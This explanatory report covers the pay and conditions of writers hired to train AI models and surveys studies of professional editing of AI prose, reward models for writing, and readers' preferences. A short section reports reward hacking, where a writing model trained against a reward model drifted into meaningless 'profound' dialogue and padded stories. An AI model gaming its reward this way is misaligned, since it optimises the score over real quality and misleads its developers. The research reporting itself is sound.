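xAI's rivals typically rely on large numbers of contractors from other firms, as Bloomberg Law noted in its June report. Scale AI, in San Francisco, recruits them through a platform called Outlier, which has 900,000 workers according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Meta invested roughly $14 billion in Scale in 2025. Surge AI runs a similar platform, Data Annotation Tech. Mercor concentrates on professionals and supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports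 that investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025 and that by July 2026 it was discussing twice as much.

Ruth Fowler's *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), an essay for WIRED, is the fullest account by a writer. Fowler, who writes and runs television dramas, began training AI models after a producer failed to pay her a six-figure sum. She had 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months.

One woman submitted ten applications, did 20 hours of unpaid tests and had an interview with an AI recruiter before she got her first job training AI models. The recruiter showed her a couple of AI-generated paragraphs about a soldier in the trenches sniffing a lavender-scented letter, and asked what she thought. She said they were bad. Six weeks later she had a job at $52 an hour, grading a chatbot's replies to people who wanted advice about their lives.

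The firm had told her to expect 20 hours a week for two months, which would have paid more than $8,000. She worked ten hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning without notice. That comes to about $1,040, or $26 an hour counting the unpaid tests. Her next project paid $70 an hour. She expected to earn $500 to $1,000 a week from it but had earned $180 by 1 December. The main batch of tasks finally arrived at nine on a Monday evening, but technical faults locked her out for a day, and other contractors had finished all the tasks by the time she got in.

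Advertised rates fell over the following year. In early 2025, Fowler saw firms offering experts $150 an hour. A year later she often saw $50 for experts and as little as $16 for the simplest work, which is less than California's minimum wage. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of people $21 an hour and invited them to join an identical one at $16. Mercor says its average rate is $105. That figure and Fowler's could both be accurate, because she was looking at advertisements across the industry, and lawyers and doctors raise an average. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* found a very wide spread between professions in October 2026. An average hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours of work people get.

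Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, and many described the same pattern as the disappointed screenwriter. Their accounts are better evidence about such a large industry than one essay, especially since contented contractors probably write fewer essays. On Surge AI's platform, people logged in to find no tasks and no explanation, which they called "the dash of death". Others did well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

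People in the industry told Dzieza that the interruptions have a technical cause. When an AI developer finds that its model is weak in some subject, it orders a batch of data, then pauses the project while it trains on the batch and looks at the results. Afterward it may want more of the same, something slightly different, or nothing. The supplier rarely knows which in advance, so it keeps many people waiting without promising them much.

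These working conditions can harm the data as well as the workers. One contractor had to write requests that a model could not handle, and the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her and asked chatbots for help. The firms forbid using chatbots because their clients are paying for human judgment.

### The companies' case and the workers'

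Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has argued that AI developers now need rubrics, or marking schemes, more than raw text. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he also discussed why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. Few magazines pay close to that for poems, but the rate is easier to understand if the poets are writing rubrics, because a developer can apply one rubric to any number of machine-written poems.

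The companies also say that contractors choose when and how much to work. Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". This defence has some merit, because people who can no longer find work in their trade can earn money at home in the evenings. Fowler made more in three days of writing shopping requests for a chatbot than in a month of teaching three hours a day at the University of California, Los Angeles.

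Fowler's account of the work shows less of that freedom. If tasks appear at night and are gone by morning, a contractor who sleeps misses the chance to be paid. A team leader told her to think of it as a second job, but many of her colleagues had no other job. The unpaid waiting and testing are a stronger complaint than the low rates, because people can compare rates before they accept, whereas nobody told Fowler that the two months of work would last only two weeks. Paying applicants for tests would be expensive for firms that test many more people than they hire, but it would also give those firms a reason to test fewer people.

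Contractors in the United States generally have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Several lawsuits allege that Mercor misclassifies its workers as contractors. The claimants cite repeated training, constant checking of messages and minimum weekly hours as signs of employment. Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million over similar claims in California, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an account by the law firm King & Siegel. A settlement does not decide whether workers are employees, so other firms can still argue that theirs are independent contractors.

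In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks the people who work on it, Euronews reported.

### Working for the developer directly

Apart from xAI, few AI developers are known to have hired writers directly. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* gives two examples. Meta hired Darius Osborne, a journalism graduate in the United States, to check AI-generated videos for faults. The German start-up tisix.io hired the freelance journalist Bettina Blass to help build a tool that turns press releases into news articles. The article also describes Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalist who spent six months training Grok at xAI and said that "a lot of writers" worked there.

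Khan and Osborne found that the work paid better than journalism. Blass, whom the start-up paid by the hour, usually earned more from journalism, as did Bisma Farooq, an Indian reporter who did piecework for the annotation firm Invisible Technologies. Four people are too few to generalize from, and Blass's case suggests that the size of the employer also matters.

The best contract rates are higher than anything xAI has advertised for writers. A television writer whom Fowler calls Jonathan got $150 an hour to evaluate scripts for OpenAI. At that rate, he needed just under 11 hours a week to match the weekly pay of a full-time Writing Specialist on the original minimum of $40 an hour. A writer with steady access to such work should prefer it unless they need the employer's health insurance, but Fowler never had steady access to anything comparable.

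Direct employment gave xAI's staff some protection when they lost their jobs. The company told the US workers it dismissed in September 2025 that it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first, so some were due eleven weeks' pay. It referred workers on international contracts to the outside agencies that had supplied them, Business Insider reported. Fowler's projects just disappeared from her screen. But xAI did not renew Khan's contract after her six months, and in 2026 it also began offering tutoring as contract work, which gives it much of the freedom to drop workers that Mercor's clients have.

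Secrecy is a bigger difference. Khan can list her work on Grok on her CV and describe it to a reporter. Contractors usually know the developer only as "the client" and sign agreements not to discuss the project, so they have difficulty showing even a good record to their next employer.

Nobody in either system seems to get public credit for the prose they improve. xAI doesn't mention equity in its job advertisements for tutors, though it offered equity to the manager who would plan their projects. The equity became a more concrete benefit once SpaceX listed on the stock market in June.

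Using outside firms also spreads confidential material more widely. Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in the spring of 2026, as Dina reported. Fowler read private messages in which chatbot users asked whether they were lovable, and wondered if those users knew that strangers would see their messages. In September, two ChatGPT users alleged in court that OpenAI lets workers at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Employing the reviewers directly would keep the messages inside one company, but strangers would still read them.

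Both kinds of employer often hire writers for work that has little to do with writing. Khan corrected transcripts and checked videos as well as fixing unnatural phrasing. Osborne felt that he used no journalism skills. On Fowler's first project, managers praised the contractors' creative minds, then asked them to justify their scores by copying sentences from the guidelines, because original language might confuse the model. That makes sense if the client wants consistent data, but it captures very little of a screenwriter's judgment. Blass came closest to passing on a craft. She spent a year and a half writing explicit rules for what reporters do from habit, beginning with the convention that the most important fact in a news story comes first.

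## Experiments in which professional writers edited AI text

The job xAI advertised in January 2026 closely resembles an earlier experiment by the software company Salesforce. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 trained writers to repair AI-written paragraphs and recorded every change. Researchers were still using data and tools from this line of work in 2026.

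The experiment grew out of a complaint about preference pairs. Normally an annotator chooses between two machine-written answers, which may differ in many ways and both be bad. An editor's revision differs from the draft only where the editor objected to something, so a model learns much more from comparing the two.

### Seven faults and 8,035 edits

All 18 writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing, the usual American postgraduate degree for authors. They were 26 to 35 years old and included magazine editors, teachers, poets, a journalist and a screenwriter. The study lists no prizes or book sales for them.

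The researchers took 1,057 published paragraphs: 815 from fiction in *The New Yorker*, 212 from travel, food and personal writing in the *New York Times*, and 30 from the advice column Dear Sugar. For each paragraph, GPT-4o wrote a question that it might have answered. Then GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B wrote a new answer, averaging 205 words. The researchers told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but this had little effect.

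Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven, which the 18 writers used for the main round. These are examples from the edited paragraphs:

| Fault | The model's text | The edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | A realization "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
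| Purple prose | Sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" |
| Poor sentence structure | One sentence joins a drunk man's laughter to his slurring | A short sentence for each |
| Lack of specificity and detail | A doctor's fall begins with "a series of whispered concerns" | A new opening lists the kinds of pain he treated |
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | The sky "seemed to hover" | It "hovered" |
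| Tense inconsistency | Snowflakes "began to drift" | They "drifted" |

The last example isn't really a mistake of tense, and some other edits are also labelled imprecisely. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The writers chose "Other" only ten times in 8,035 edits, so the list covers nearly everything they wanted to change, even if they sometimes disagreed about which label to use.

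Most edits replaced a phrase with another of similar length. Only 8% added much text, but some of those additions made a big difference. In one paragraph, a model had written of a brief reprieve from "unsaid words". The editor explained that the woman "hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". The model's version implied a secret but never specified one, and trimming would not have fixed that.

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, without knowing which model had written it. Some writers were much harsher than others (one's median score was 7, another's was 2), so the researchers rescaled the scores. After rescaling, the three models scored almost the same. GPT-4o and Claude averaged 5.2 on non-fiction and Llama averaged 5.0, while all three averaged about 4.5 on fiction.

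The models also tended to use the same phrases. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs, and the writers changed more than half of the phrases built like "a mix of pride and". Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained on the same books and collected preferences from some of the same people, through Scale AI. If they were right, a company that employs its own writers, as xAI does, might at least get a model that writes differently.

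### How much a model can edit for itself

The researchers next gave each model examples of the writers' edits and had it find and rewrite the faults in its own paragraphs. Twelve of the writers then ranked the draft, the professional edit and the automatic edit of each of 200 paragraphs. Three writers judged each paragraph, and none judged a paragraph they had seen before. The professional edits had an average rank of 1.50, the automatic edits 1.99 and the drafts 2.51, so automatic editing closed about half the gap in rank between the drafts and the professional edits.

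For 100 of the paragraphs, the researchers told the model which phrases the professional editor had marked. This made no difference to the average rank, so the models' weakness must have been in rewriting rather than in finding faults. They were good at removing decoration, such as changing "Confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". But when a model had to make a description of a man more specific, it gave him a face like "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

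The judges in this test had all been paid to spend hours marking these seven faults, so they were bound to notice when the faults were gone. No ordinary readers took part. The risk that automatic editing will introduce errors is also hard to see in fiction, where a changed detail is rarely an error. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to correct only the grammar of people's writing still changed its meaning significantly. Such changes would matter a good deal to the journalists and medical writers on xAI's list.

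### A reward model trained on the edits

In the follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 of the edited paragraphs, which is probably the use xAI had in mind for such edits. They started with ModernBERT, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Each paragraph provided four training examples. Two contained both the draft and the revision, once in each order, with the revision as the right answer. The other two each contained one version alone with the writer's score.

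To test it, they assembled a benchmark of 4,729 judgments from five collections. The table shows how often the reward model, and GPT-4o given no examples, chose the text that counted as better. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Collection | What the pairs compare | Judgments | Reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by prize-winning authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8% | 7.5% |
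| Art or Artifice | Long stories from *The New Yorker* and from AI | 144 | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraphs, unedited and edited | 1,206 | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Paragraphs by famous authors and imitations by MFA students | 300 | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, with votes from the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | 4,729 | 74.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o chose machine imitations over writing by authors such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux more than 90% of the time. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar bias. Human readers found AI and human stories about equally good on most measures, while an AI judge gave every AI story full marks for originality. A developer who uses a model to grade prose without training it for the task therefore risks rewarding the habits that editors remove.

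Synthetic Mirror inflates the reward model's average. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored 100% on that collection, so a model can do well on it just by recognizing machine-written text. Without Synthetic Mirror, the reward model's average drops to 67.9%.

Its result on LMArena, the site where xAI boasted of Grok 4.1's lead, was no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the site's votes are noisy, which is likely, but the public may also want something different from what MFA graduates want. A company that hires literary editors and also wants to win on LMArena may be training its model toward conflicting goals.

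The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' corrections, so that each model learned to name a fault, replace the phrase and produce the finished paragraph. The original models wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and the fine-tuned versions produced 20 edits of each draft. The reward model scored every draft and edit. For each draft, the researchers discarded any edits that scored lower than the draft and kept the highest-scoring edit, along with another picked at random.

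Nine professional writers ranked the three texts without knowing which was which:

| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

A randomly chosen edit was only slightly better than the draft, even after the worst edits were removed. Most of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts, which suggests that the writers' edits were more useful for teaching the model to judge writing than for teaching it to write. Choosing this way also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write twenty versions for each one a user sees.

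The writers preferred the text with the higher reward model score 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the scores were more than one point apart. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scored text only 55% of the time. The scores are therefore good for telling bad paragraphs from decent ones, but very little help in choosing between two decent ones.

One published example shows the limits of the top-scoring edits. In the draft, a narrator recalls a father's faith in his child's first novel. The reward model scored the draft 3.30 out of 10 and the best edit 6.84. The edit is shorter and has much less padding, but it ends with "I swear I can still hear him now", which many editors would also have cut.

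### Training against an imperfect judge

The writing models in that experiment were never trained on the reward model's scores. Such training risks reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that appeared when a model was trained this way on creative writing. By the tenth training step, characters exchanged lines that sounded profound but meant nothing, such as "I want to die", answered by "You are dead". By the twenty-fifth, stories ran well past 2,000 words and had begun to include epilogues.

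A more accurate judge may not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for short stories, one that gives only a verdict and one that writes out its reasoning first. The researchers needed many thousands of comparisons and did not use human readers to make them. Instead, they trained a large Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with users' votes as the measure of quality, and treated its verdicts as correct. That model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

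The judges that reasoned predicted the large model's judgments of existing stories more accurately at every size tested. But when the researchers used both kinds of judge to train writing models, the judges that gave only a verdict produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. In one of these, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 as training continued, while the model trained with the verdict-only judge reached 961.

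The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The large model gave only verdicts too, which may have favoured judges that did the same. Still, the result raises doubts about xAI's use of reasoning models as reward models for Grok 4.1's style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) had found reasoning judges clearly more accurate on 1,800 pairs of error-free texts of equal length, and a developer could easily have treated such a result as conclusive. Human editors would be most useful if they read the model's new output throughout training, when the reward model is most likely to go wrong, and not just before it starts.

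### How far experts agree

Professional writers disagree about what to edit, which limits how closely a reward model can match their taste. Three of the writers in the 2024 study edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made about 6 each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in what they chose to change was 0.57, but it fell to 0.23 when the researchers also required the edits to have the same label. Even when all three disliked a description of numbers that glared "like an unsolvable riddle", they fixed it differently. One wrote that the numbers "stared back", another deleted the phrase, and the third had the numbers racing "to some unseemly height".

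The writers agreed more when they only ranked finished versions. Their 600 rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.505, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

Other studies mostly found less agreement. They usually report it as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experts gave 48 stories a pass or a fail on points of craft, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.48. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators decided whether news articles and answers to questions were "slop", the popular word for bad AI text. Their kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, which is close to chance.

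A developer can get more consistent data by training the judges and leaving out disputed pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common marking scheme to produce the 1,800 pairs in *Beyond Correctness*. The dataset included a pair only if at least two of three judges agreed and the scores were at least a point apart. This selection is sensible for a test, but as training data the pairs would teach a model only the easy part of an editor's job.

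The alternative is to write the criteria down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's taste a written list of criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. For fiction, these included book deals, magazine editors' selections, awards and readers' votes. They had AI models propose as many criteria as possible for predicting which texts succeeded, and estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with a formula that ecologists use to count animals they haven't caught. Then they trained another model directly on the texts and outcomes, and compared its predictions with those based on the criteria.

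Written criteria captured at least 85% of what the directly trained model could predict in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review. The rest may be the unspoken knowledge of good readers. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several other explanations, but they don't claim that this one is right. They also found that reward models that gave more weight to the written criteria lost more of the taste that the criteria didn't capture.

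This counts against the preference of Mercor's chief executive for marking schemes, at least where fiction is concerned.

### Stories that resemble one another

An editor who sees one paragraph at a time can't tell that the model has written the same story for somebody else. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested for this repetition in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. They had ten models write stories for the same 44 prompts, taken from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on suggested themes. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot.

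When the first story was by a model and the annotators had to choose between a human's story and a different model's, they chose the model's 91% of the time. An automatic method, which matched the annotators' choices on 82% of the sample, extended the comparison to all ten models. A second story by the same model won 80% to 90% of its comparisons for most models, while a second human story won 31%.

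The lowest figure for any model was 63%, for a version of the small open model OLMo that had been fine-tuned but had not yet gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. This somewhat supports the idea that the later stages of training narrow a model's range, although two other versions of OLMo were in the contest and probably took some of its wins.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues are more sceptical that models give similar answers. They re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study best known for reporting that models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all wrote about a river or a weaver. They gave 15 newer models the same request 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used 36 other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Their main objection is that the original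 study had no human answers for comparison. Any two replies to the same request will be alike to some degree, and the original study's test counted 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas as near-identical. Thennal D K and Hatzel did compare models with people, so this objection doesn't apply to their result.

The studies seem to disagree about whether better instructions help. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling a model what to avoid, or making its word choices more random, did little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), adding an author's biography to the request made AI-written chapters noticeably less alike. A model may need new material to work from, which a list of things to avoid doesn't provide.

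Editing could make the problem better or worse. The three editors of the riddle each replaced it differently, and Chakrabarty and colleagues welcomed such differences as a protection against sameness. Training on a reward model's single score would tend to remove them. Good prose may also be less predictable than models make it. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the reward model described above to score professional prose. In about a third of its comparisons, scores were highest for passages that were much more surprising than average, but not for the most surprising ones.

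### How many edits, and whose

The 2024 study paid writers $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. The 1,000 paragraphs behind the reward model therefore took about 120 hours and cost $4,000. One full-time Writing Specialist could do the same work in three weeks, for $4,800 at xAI's original minimum rate or $15,000 at its maximum. xAI could have afforded this many times over, since these sums are tiny by the standards of AI training.

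Nobody has published data on how much the next 1,000 edits would add. Grok would surely need more than one batch, because xAI wanted twelve kinds of writing and the reward model was most reliable on fiction, which made up most of its training data. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied people revising AI-written abstracts of computer science papers and found that extensive changes were often ineffective. Its sample of expert editors was small, but the finding is a reason for caution about the academic speciality in xAI's advertisement.

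The research offers little support for xAI's demand for famous authors. The people whose edits trained the reward model were MFA graduates and students, and none of these experiments had prize-winners edit or judge the same paragraphs. The closest evidence is how the model scored prize-winners' own prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained it with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 that MFA students had published in respected magazines, labelled 7.5. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for 50 excerpts by award-winning authors, 8.6 for MFA students' imitations of those excerpts, and about 7.0 for the best AI models' writing from the same detailed outlines.

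The reward model was trained on labels that put the famous authors 2.5 points ahead of the students, but its own scores for the two groups differed by only 0.3. The students, though, were following outlines of the authors' own paragraphs, so the authors had already done the inventing. When AI models were given a 30-word outline instead, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. A famous novelist's advantage over a good MFA graduate may be mostly invention, and correcting someone else's 200 words leaves little room for it. In November, SpaceXSI stopped requiring prizes and book deals, which moved its hiring closer to the kind of writer who had produced the published results.

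### From paragraphs to books

The editors in these experiments worked on passages of at most a few hundred words. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose paragraphs to save money and reduce the writers' workload, and warned that this would miss problems with structure and theme that appear only in longer pieces.

Length alone is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a system built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, the upper end being the length of a full novel. Neither consistency nor quality fell noticeably as the stories grew, but both were measured by benchmarks, which don't show whether anyone would want to finish the book. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports, drawing on early results from a study of complete AI-written novels, that the same model produces markedly different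 fiction depending on the prompts and workflow.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tested first chapters by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and a model built for fiction. The two general models did best on clarity and consistency from one passage to the next. Novels often need the opposite, such as a question that stays open for 200 pages or a fact withheld until it will have emotional force. An editor who receives only one paragraph and doesn't know what comes later in the book can't mark where it answers a question or reveals a fact too early.

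## Models trained on authors' books, and how readers judged them

An author and an editor have already corrected the prose in a published book, and a copy usually costs less than an hour of a Writing Specialist's time, so a developer might train on books instead of hiring writers. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who led the editing experiments, tested this idea with a copyright scholar and an information scientist. In their study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated the same famous authors, and readers chose between the results.

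### Thirty authors and thirty models

The writers were 28 people from leading American MFA programmes. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and could take as long as they liked. Five doctoral students in English literature chose 50 authors for them to imitate, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Virginia Woolf and Stephen King. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one further passage, and then had to write their own version of it.

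In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and worked only from the samples and descriptions.

For the second condition, the researchers bought e-books of the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the contents of each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passages from their descriptions. The training works as it did for Marta and the chair leg, except that a novelist's published words replace the editor's and there is no bad draft to correct. The training data excluded the passages that the contestants had to recreate. The researchers also checked whether the models were copying the books, and found little overlap in wording.

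GPT-4o had probably already trained on many books, but the last stage of training here used only one author's work.

### What the readers chose

The 28 writers also judged passages, but never their own. The researchers recruited another 516 judges online, all college-educated native speakers from the United States or Britain. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to the author's style. The judges made 10,920 choices in total.

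The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds of their choosing it are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of their choosing the human passage are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and anything below 1 favours the human writers. Because this calculation squares the odds, the ratios make preferences look stronger than the percentages do. The table gives both the ratios and the percentages calculated from them.

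| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

At the two lowest ratios, the MFA writers picked the human passage between two and a half and three times as often as the AI one, though Chakrabarty and his co-authors call these ratios "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing. The writers still clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, but fine-tuning reversed that preference. Their preference for the fine-tuned AI's writing on quality was modest. Allowing for sampling error, the true share choosing AI could be from about 52% to 63%.

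General readers leaned towards the AI prose even before the models were fine-tuned, but they hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs. Their kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the MFA writers. Most of the public may therefore prefer AI prose on average, even if there is no particular passage that most people would call good.

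Fine-tuning also made the passages harder for AI detectors to identify. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and clichés explained about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. Editors in Chakrabarty's earlier work had marked individual clichés, but here fine-tuning reduced them without anyone marking them.

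Fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276. The median was $81, about two hours' pay at xAI's original minimum rate. The MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for the same number of words. Results were no better for authors with a large body of work than for those with a small one, so a developer could do this for a writer with only a few books. The $81 excludes the price of the e-books and the labour of planning a novel and making it out of hundreds of short passages.

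### A contest between imitators

The famous authors did not compete. Judges rating quality never saw Rushdie's own passage, only imitations of Rushdie by an MFA writer and a machine. Few writers do their best work in someone else's voice, and the preparation was also unequal. Each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the writer had 20 extracts and whatever they had already read. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented graduate at imitating a famous author, but not that it writes better than the graduate does in a story of their own.

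As in the earlier comparison of prize-winners with their imitators, the instructions supplied the events of each passage, so neither side had to invent them.

Fine-tuned AI came out ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but the individual results are weaker than they look. The researchers compared only one passage from each model with three human ones, so a single unusually good or bad passage could decide an author's result. For authors who don't write in English, such as Han Kang, the researchers used one translator's versions throughout to keep the voice consistent, so the model of Han learned the translator's English as much as Han's own style.

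All three models are now old. The newest large test with readers is a quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as support. More than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, but people who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI are not typical readers, and 54% is a narrow lead. No similar published test of late-2026 models was found, so the gap could be wider by now.

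For a company that wants prose in one known voice, books seem much better value than hired authors. Grok, however, has to write in many voices, and Chakrabarty and his co-authors made 30 separate models rather than trying to blend 30 authors into one house style. Books also don't show which of a model's new drafts are better, so a developer who wants a reward model still needs people to compare them. And the most valuable edits may be in fields such as web copy, where there are few admired books to train on.

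### When readers think a machine wrote it

The judges in this study did not know who had written what they read, as a chatbot's user does. It matters a great deal to booksellers whether readers would still prefer AI prose if it were labeled. 비즈한국's *The Overflow of 'AI Creations', We Must Draw a Minimum Line*, a column on culture, cites an experiment at Charles University in Prague to argue that readers should be told whether an author is human, but this evidence is easy to misread. According to the columnist, readers liked AI poems better until they learned who had written them, and then the scores changed.

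In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write one more stanza for each. They left its answers unedited because they wanted the sort of text that people produce with the least effort. Then 126 native speakers, mostly young and recruited from students and the researchers' acquaintances, each read 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets. The readers guessed who had written each stanza and rated it. They learned the answers only after they had finished.

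Readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and only 40.2% of the time for modern poems. Confidence and some background in poetry made no difference, though few of the readers were experts. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average liking was 2.0 for the AI stanzas and 1.4 for the poets' stanzas. The average was 2.3 for stanzas they *believed* were human and 1.0 for those they believed were AI. The columnist misreads these last two scores as the effect of revealing who wrote the stanzas.

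Those readers may have rated a stanza lower because they suspected a machine wrote it, or they may have suspected a machine because they disliked the stanza. Marklová and colleagues report "a strong authorship bias" in their abstract, but they concede in the paper that their data can't show the direction of the effect.

The model probably succeeded partly because its stanzas were easier to understand. One free-verse poem describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of glowing jellyfish, and GPT-4.5 continued it with a rhyming stanza in which time stops as one person looks into another's eyes. Readers rated the model's modern stanzas well above the poets' for making sense, by 2.5 to 1.6. A poet's stanza from the middle of a difficult poem probably also loses more than a machine's when people read it without the rest of the poem.

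A team at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań tested the effect of authorship labels by giving 123 adults the same poem, attributed at random to a person, to an AI or to nobody. Science in Poland's *Algorithm as a poet?* reports that readers who thought an AI had written it found it less innovative and less beautiful. Differences in the text can't explain this result, but a single poem is a slim basis for a general rule.

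Researchers at the University of Michigan found the same penalty in a series of experiments with stories and other creative writing by ChatGPT. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce it. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that "if readers believe AI is involved," they find the work less authentic and enjoy it less. A publisher that pays an editor to rework an AI draft may therefore get a better book but little credit from readers who know AI was involved.

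Listeners also seem to want to know whether music is made by AI. The Korean column cites a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the music service Deezer. In it, 97% could not tell AI music from human music and 80% wanted AI music labeled, though their answers don't show what they will pay for.

None of the experiments described here tested how readers judge prose as good as the fine-tuned passages when it is honestly labeled as AI-written. Readers might still prefer it, or the label might cancel the advantage. Chakrabarty and his co-authors leave this open and point out that price could matter more than the prose or the label, since someone might knowingly buy an AI-written novel if it cost far less. A law requiring labels would still depend largely on publishers' honesty if detectors catch only one passage in 30.

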